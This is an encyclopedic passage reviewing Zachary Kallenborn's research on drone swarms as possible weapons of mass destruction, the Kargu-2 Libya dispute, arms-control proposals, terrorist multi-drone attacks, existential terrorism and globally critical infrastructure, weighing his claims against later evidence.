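Some scholars would drop the term "WMD" because it groups nuclear bombs with far less destructive weapons and is open to political misuse. Critics cite the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when talk of WMD may have made suspected chemical and biological weapons sound as dangerous as nuclear ones.

Kallenborn replied in War on the Rocks in July 2020 that the alternatives have the same fault. He argued that "CBRN" also groups weapons that have little in common and offers no guidance on new ones. He conceded that the term is more precise and that he often uses it.

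He also cited a 2012 Washington Post poll on Syria. It found that 17% of respondents favoured American military involvement, rising to 63% if Syria used chemical weapons on its people and 70% if it lost control of them. Kallenborn inferred that chemical weapons change people's minds on their own, so the label "WMD" is not the cause. The poll is weaker evidence than he suggested, because it did not compare responses to "chemical weapons" and "WMD", and people may fear chemical weapons partly because politicians have called them WMD for decades.

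His other argument was that arms control has worked unusually well for WMD. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have all joined the main treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, while China, Russia and the United States stayed out of the landmine treaty. But each of the WMD treaties covers a specific type of weapon, so a treaty could cover autonomous swarms without settling whether they are WMD.

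### Press coverage and the Libya dispute

The study quickly reached a wider audience. In June 2020, Forbes applied it to a lethal swarm that the US Army was developing, as AviationPros' *U.S. Army’s New Drone Swarm May Be a Weapon of Mass Destruction* noted. That swarm was meant to destroy tanks, which are easier to recognise than enemy soldiers, so it is a less clear example of a WMD than the headline implied. HSToday's *Should Killer Drone Swarms Be Considered Weapons of Mass Destruction?* covered the Modern War Institute version of the study.

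Kallenborn repeated the argument in an online talk on 19 February, evidently in 2021, which START's *Swarms of Mass Destruction* records. In the talk, he compared swarms to chemical weapons, non-contagious biological weapons and perhaps small nuclear ones. That April he published "Meet the Future Weapon of Mass Destruction, the Drone Swarm" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. In an apparent copy on KCIS, he wrote that getting drones to collaborate and drop bombs was no longer novel, but that a reliable military system would still need serious testing.

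A second Bulletin article, in May 2021, drew far more attention. It was about the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone that can operate manually or autonomously. A UN panel had reported that in 2020, during Libya's civil war, drones "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. According to Connecticut Public (2021), the panel attributed the attacks to uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". The panel did not say which weapon hit whom, or that an autonomous weapon had killed anyone.

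Kallenborn's central claim was that if anyone had died in an autonomous attack, it would probably be the first known case of AI-based autonomous weapons killing people. But Gizmodo Australia quotes a bolder line from the article, which called the drone's use "a new chapter in autonomous weapons", one in which they fight and kill. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) reported that a drone able to select its own targets had attacked soldiers, but said it was unclear whether any had died.

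He was more careful afterwards. In George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021), he said that the Kargu-2 could attack people autonomously, but that it was unknown whether it had done so. Turkey denied using it that way. UNIDIR added that operators had still programmed the drones for their mission, which is a form of human control. The incident is reasonable evidence that such weapons exist, but not that one has killed on its own. It is not evidence about AFADS, because the panel's account does not describe a swarm.

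### Partial limits and uneven spread

Kallenborn argued for a partial ban on autonomous weapons in Foreign Policy in October 2020, and developed the argument the next year in Brookings' *Applying arms-control frameworks to autonomous weapons*. He noted that landmines have gone off without a human decision since the American Civil War, and that some newer systems save lives. One defence against rocket-propelled grenades reacts in under a millisecond, while a person takes about 250 milliseconds.

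His worry is machine learning, which he calls brittle: a small, irrelevant change in what a system sees can cause a large error. A sticky note was enough to make one advanced vision system take an apple for an iPod. He suggested two ways of drawing a line:

- A treaty could cover only weapons that use machine learning to attack people, just as the landmine treaty covers anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle ones.
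- Rules could become stricter with the risk to civilians, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does by sorting chemicals into three schedules. A ship's missile defences would face the lightest rules, and autonomous CBRN weapons would be off limits.

Kallenborn hoped that narrow rules would win over military powers that refuse a general ban. The rules would also address the risk he cares about most, without requiring agreement on a definition of WMD.

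Kallenborn's 2024 paper examined which countries would acquire swarms. A 2020 count had found 38 states with armed drone programmes and another 28 developing them, but he expected swarms to spread unevenly. A state needs drones, payloads, control stations and software to manage the swarm, plus enough factories and transport to keep it going. Ukraine was losing an estimated 10,000 drones a month. Some governments also dislike armed drones, though they can change their minds, as Germany did after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

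He thought export controls could slow the spread, but acknowledged that the crucial software fits on a thumb drive. Better defences would also help. High-powered microwaves can disable many drones cheaply, but one such system, Leonidas, costs about $16.5 million and has a short range.

Kallenborn argued that unreliability might hold states back, because soldiers do not want a weapon that hits the wrong target. This complicates the WMD claim, since most armies should have the least interest in the swarms that best fit it. If better AI makes swarms attractive, it will also weaken the case for calling them WMD. By then he was describing drone swarms as "potential future" WMD, a more cautious phrase than in 2020, though he no longer limited the label to fully autonomous swarms.

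### Washington and Geneva in late 2026

In 2020 Kallenborn wrote that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, effectively ruled out AFADS by requiring appropriate human judgement before a system could target people. He overstated the barrier, because the directive allowed senior officials to approve such weapons after a special review, and a 2023 revision kept that exception. His warning that the policy was vague and easy to change has held up better. Tan (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that there was still no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

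The Pentagon has meanwhile made autonomy a priority. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). By 2 December, an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for establishing it, according to Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

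International talks have moved more slowly. According to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report, fifty states had called for negotiations on binding rules, with 25 days of meetings in 2027. The United States preferred to leave controls largely to individual countries, according to the same summary. The UN conference in Geneva ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but its legal status remains unsettled. Russia had refused the word "negotiate", Løvold wrote in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

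The conference works by consensus, so one country can block a deal. Kallenborn's narrower rules might attract more military powers than a general ban, but they would face the same veto. Governments also have not adopted his classification in choosing where to negotiate, and hold these talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

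## Terrorism, human extinction and global infrastructure

Kallenborn's 2020 study dealt mainly with states, but his next large project examined what terrorists might do with several drones at once. He wrote it with Philipp Bleek, his co-author on CBRN weapons, and Gary Ackerman, who directed START's Unconventional Weapons and Technology Division until 2017. According to Stone (2023), in *Assessing The Risks of Existential Terrorism and AI*, Ackerman is an associate professor and associate dean at the University at Albany and has testified to a Senate committee on why terrorists might want nuclear weapons. Most of Ackerman's research is more data-driven than his work with Kallenborn.

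### Terrorists with more than one drone

The project's main result was *A Plague of Locusts* (Kallenborn, Ackerman and Bleek, 2023), an article that *Terrorism and Political Violence* published online in May 2022 and in print the next year. The article treated the threat as a function of motivation and capability, meaning that a group has to want to attack with many drones and be able to do it. It covered both true swarms and drones en masse, and drew on earlier research into terrorist innovation, suicide bombing, air power and CBRN terrorism.

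Kallenborn and colleagues thought the motivation for attacking with several drones was easy to understand. Such an attack might kill many people, strike precisely, get past defences designed for one drone at a time and attract publicity, all at less risk to the attackers. Capability was the greater obstacle, because the attack takes skill that a group can acquire only slowly, and it may well fail. They expected jihadist and other Middle Eastern militants to gain the capability first. The Islamic State, Hezbollah, Hamas and the Houthis had all already used individual drones, and some groups could count on help from a state.

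A short version, *Swarming Terror* (Kallenborn, Ackerman and Bleek, 2022), explained that the main obstacle is controlling many drones at once. Anyone can buy 50 drones, but most terrorist cells have only a handful of members. Research from 2008 had estimated that a pilot's performance collapses with more than about four drones in the air. A large organisation could train more pilots, though coordinating a dozen of them would still be difficult. A lone attacker would need software that lets the drones coordinate themselves, which takes much more expertise than flying a single drone. Small commercial drones also carry only a few pounds, so a group that wants to kill many people may do better with older methods.

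Kallenborn has also studied older methods of attack. His research on rampage terrorism covers attackers who use ordinary means such as a vehicle, as in New Orleans in 2025.

The three authors wanted police and intelligence agencies to agree on warning signs, and drone sellers to check who was buying in bulk. They also pointed to a legal gap in the United States, where only certain federal authorities may operate counter-drone systems, so the private owners of a power station or refinery cannot run their own. They suggested a national network of defences that the government could operate remotely.

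### How the forecast has fared

West Point's Combating Terrorism Center published two long studies of terrorist drone use in 2025. In the center's journal, CTC Sentinel (2025), Don Rassler and Yannick Veilleux-Lepage described long periods of little change broken by short bursts of innovation. The Islamic State caused one burst between 2014 and 2018 by arming commercial drones in large numbers. Most other groups then copied its methods without going much further. The Houthis were an exception, and Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage attributed their long-range drones mainly to Iranian support.

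This record fits much of the 2022 forecast. Hamas used many small drones and 35 larger ones of its own design in its attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. State support was again decisive in late 2024, when Ukrainian intelligence reportedly sent about 150 drones and 20 experienced operators to Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham, the Islamist group that soon afterwards overthrew the Syrian government.

David Hambling, writing for the Combating Terrorism Center in July 2025, was surprised that attacks with consumer drones had not been more common. The obstacles Kallenborn and his co-authors described explain why attacks with many drones are rare, but not why single-drone attacks are. Motivation may better explain the rarity of single-drone attacks, as may the greater familiarity of other weapons.

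The forecast was less successful on geography. Lyammouri and Milnes (2026), in *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel*, counted 245 drone incidents involving armed groups in seven West and Central African countries between September 2023 and early July 2026. JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate, accounted for more than 100 cases in three years, according to The Guardian's *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (2026). JNIM is jihadist, as the forecast expected, but the Azawad Liberation Front, a separatist movement in northern Mali, is neither jihadist nor Middle Eastern. In March 2026 it sent about 25 drones against a military camp at Gao airport. Lyammouri and Milnes knew of only three other non-state forces that had attacked on that scale: Hezbollah, Hamas and the opposition in Myanmar.

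African groups have also needed less outside help than the Middle Eastern record suggests. Rassler told ADF Magazine's *Drone terror rising* (2026) that their innovations were "mostly homegrown" and drew on what they could find online about Ukraine. *The ungoverned sky* (Paterson and Khalil, 2026) found a sharp rise over five years in violent domestic plots involving drones in Western countries.

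In Kallenborn's terms, the Gao attack used drones en masse rather than a true swarm, so there is still no clear case of terrorists or rebels using a true swarm. News reports called the attack a swarm. Lyammouri and Milnes did too, but noted that it did not meet stricter definitions.

However, the number of trained pilots is becoming less of a limit. By early 2025 the Ukrainian company Swarmer had software that let one person control up to seven drones. Ukrainian units later used its system in combat more than 100 times, with three to eight drones at a time, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Cipher Brief. If such software spreads, what a group can do will depend less on how many trained pilots it has.

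### Could terrorists end humanity?

In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) defined the term as violence by a group or individual that might cause human extinction or a global collapse of civilisation, whether or not the attackers intend it. Few acts of terrorism come close to that scale. A nuclear bomb in New York would be a catastrophe, but humanity would survive it unless it set off something much larger.

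Most terrorists would not want extinction. They "have constituencies and things they want to achieve", Kallenborn told George Mason University, and a nationalist who kills everyone has no nation left. Kallenborn and Ackerman identified three beliefs that could lead a group to a different conclusion:

- The world is corrupt, and someone must destroy it so that a better one can follow. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995, hoped to start an apocalyptic war.
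- Humanity is a plague on nature. RISE, a Chicago group of the 1970s, wanted to wipe out humankind and repopulate the Earth with a few environmentally minded revolutionaries, according to Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism’s Existential Threat*.
- Life is mostly suffering, so ending it would be a kindness. Philosophers have discussed this as an implication of "negative utilitarianism", which aims to minimise suffering, but Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no violent group that had adopted it.

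Among eight billion people, a few almost certainly want to end the world. But one person could hardly do it alone, and a group needs a shared ideology. Very few ideologies call for everyone's death, which is the main reassurance in this part of the argument.

Kallenborn and Ackerman then separated three routes to extinction. In an "existential attack", terrorists cause the disaster themselves or provoke states into causing it. This would take extraordinary ability. Biotechnology was the only existing technology they thought terrorists might plausibly use alone, and experts disagree about whether even that is feasible. Terrorists could not obtain enough nuclear weapons, so they would have to bring about a war between states, which would depend on leaders reacting exactly as the terrorists hoped. Kallenborn and Ackerman also considered artificial superintelligence, AI that is better than people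 at every mental task. In 2023 they put the immediate risk from it at zero because nobody had built it, but they expected the risk to rise at once if someone did.

An "existential spoiler" stops people from preventing a disaster that is already on its way. Their example is the sabotage of a mission to deflect an asteroid, which might require only modest ability but would have to happen at the right time. In 2022, astronomers found an asteroid large enough to destroy humanity, but they do not expect it to cross Earth's orbit for centuries. Sabotaging a mission might therefore achieve nothing today but could be fatal in 2300.

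"Systemic harm" is accidental. After a large biological attack, for instance, governments might restrict research so severely that scientists could not respond to a later pandemic. A major attack could also divert government money and attention from other dangers, much as the September 2001 attacks redirected American policy.

Kallenborn and Ackerman concluded that the likelihood of terrorists causing existential harm was "extremely low", at least in the near to medium term, because an attack would require too much skill and the other two routes would depend on too much coincidence.

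### Is a tiny chance of extinction a priority?

Kallenborn and Ackerman argued that studying such an unlikely threat helps establish the most harm a small group could do and makes researchers look beyond direct attacks. The spoiler idea is the best evidence for the second point, since an analyst who counts only weapons and casualties would miss it. Ackerman told Stone that the paper was "largely a thought experiment" and that he would not lose sleep over the threat.

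They argue more broadly that the consequences of extinction would be so vast that even a very small probability deserves attention. If the chance of extinction by terrorism were one in a million each year, that would amount to an average of 8,000 deaths a year among the eight billion people alive, which would justify a sizeable effort. If the chance were one in a billion, the average would be eight. Counting the future generations who would never be born makes both figures much larger. These probabilities are only illustrations, and the paper does not estimate the real one. Because the probability is unknown and the potential loss is enormous, this reasoning can justify almost any budget.

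Past cases cannot provide a reliable estimate of the risk either, because nobody would be left to study a successful attack, and failed attempts may differ from one that would succeed. Even with a reliable estimate, governments would need to know how much a given measure would reduce the risk and what it would cost before they could set priorities.

Scholars in critical terrorism studies raise a different objection, that governments and the media already exaggerate terrorism by calling it an existential threat, and that this language has helped to justify sweeping laws, torture and indefinite detention. They mostly criticise the claim that ordinary terrorism endangers Western civilisation, which Kallenborn and Ackerman do not make. But the objection still applies to how governments might use the paper. Kallenborn and Ackerman themselves asked what a state might feel entitled to do if it believed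 humanity was at risk, and warned that states could use the idea as a smokescreen for brutality.

This problem affects their recommendation that intelligence or police agencies monitor groups with active apocalyptic beliefs, including some that had never been involved in terrorism. They acknowledged that such monitoring would be hard to reconcile with freedom of religion and speech. Overreaction is also one of their examples of systemic harm, so a government that gave existential terrorism too high a priority could make matters worse.

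Most of their other proposals are modest. Existing officers could specialise in the subject, and a major climate summit would need much the same security as any other meeting of world leaders. Planetary defence missions would need more, such as keeping critical details secret and perhaps watching for insiders who show extreme hatred of humanity. A risk that is unlikely but vastly harmful justifies research and cheap precautions like these, but not new police powers or diverting large sums from work on more likely dangers.

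Press coverage made the threat sound more immediate. Forbes and Newsweek reported on the work in the summer of 2023. George Mason University posted a notice of the Forbes article titled *New report warns terrorists could cause human extinction* (2023), which did not indicate in its title how unlikely the authors thought this was. In July 2023, Netflix released *Unknown: Killer Robots*, a documentary on military AI in which Kallenborn appears.

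When asked around that time whether drones and AI would eventually destroy humanity, Kallenborn told George Mason University "No," but added that it was "a plausible enough scenario that it's worth taking seriously".

### Infrastructure that the whole world relies on

The existential terrorism paper had suggested building more seed banks, so that losing one would matter less. At King's College London, Kallenborn studied such shared facilities in their own right. He worked with Henry Willis of RAND, an American research organisation, who had studied global catastrophic risks.

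Kallenborn and Willis define globally critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that losing them would have "a debilitating impact on numerous countries across multiple geographic regions". They adapted the wording from an American definition of national critical infrastructure. The two definitions differ in how far the damage would spread. A town's water plant matters locally, the shared power grid of the United States and Canada matters to two countries, and Taiwan's semiconductor factories matter almost everywhere.

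They gave three reasons why infrastructure might pass this test. It may work as a single global system, like the SWIFT network that carries messages between banks. It may provide a service that is hard to replace. Or it may be a chokepoint that handles a large share of the world's traffic or production.

The Panama Canal is a chokepoint that carries about 5% of global trade. If it closed, ships could go around, but the delay and expense would affect factories waiting for parts. When the container ship *Ever Given* blocked the Suez Canal for six days in March 2021, it held up an estimated $9.6 billion of trade a day, or nearly $58 billion in all.

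The Svalbard Global Seed Vault in Norway is critical because it stores backup seeds from tens of thousands of food crops. Like the asteroid mission, it matters only in a particular emergency. Losing the vault might have little effect for years, but it could be disastrous if a catastrophe then destroyed crops elsewhere.

The central difficulty is that countries depend on facilities they cannot regulate. Kallenborn had used the 2019 attack on Saudi oil facilities to show what cheap drones could do, but here it illustrates this dependence. China, India, Japan, South Korea and the United States, the biggest buyers of Saudi oil, had no authority to order better protection and could only seek it through diplomacy, money or military aid. The problem therefore falls partly to foreign and defence ministries, which do not usually manage infrastructure.

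Some countries have used force instead. Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt in 1956 after it nationalised the Suez Canal, and the United States invaded Panama in 1989 partly to protect the Panama Canal treaty. Host countries can also use their position, as Kazakhstan did in 2023 when it seized Russian property at the Baikonur spaceport over a $26 million debt.

Even agreeing on a list would be difficult, because governments do not want to reveal what they depend on. Kallenborn and Willis suggest that host countries nominate their own facilities. Panama could propose its canal, and the United States could support the bid without disclosing any secret assessment of how much it needs the canal. This gets around the secrecy problem, but governments would have a reason to nominate too many facilities, since a place on the list might bring foreign aid.

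The definition does little to limit the list. Kallenborn and Willis set no threshold for "debilitating" and leave that to policymakers. Their examples include the Amazon forests, the World Trade Organization and ITER, an experimental fusion project in France. An interruption at ITER would set back research, but it seems unlikely to debilitate numerous countries soon. Without a threshold, the concept is more useful for drawing attention to neglected facilities than for deciding which to protect first.

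Kallenborn presented the idea on 1 April 2025 in the speaker series of Strategic Multilayer Assessment, a Pentagon programme that brings in outside experts. He predicted that such infrastructure could become a "geopolitical battleground" between global powers, and called for a more formal way to identify it. He and Willis submitted their paper the following month and thanked attendees of the series for comments.

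*Risk Analysis* published the paper in November 2025, and the trade publication HSToday covered it in *New Analysis Highlights Growing Risks to Globally Critical Infrastructure*. The paper is Kallenborn's latest known publication as of December 2026.
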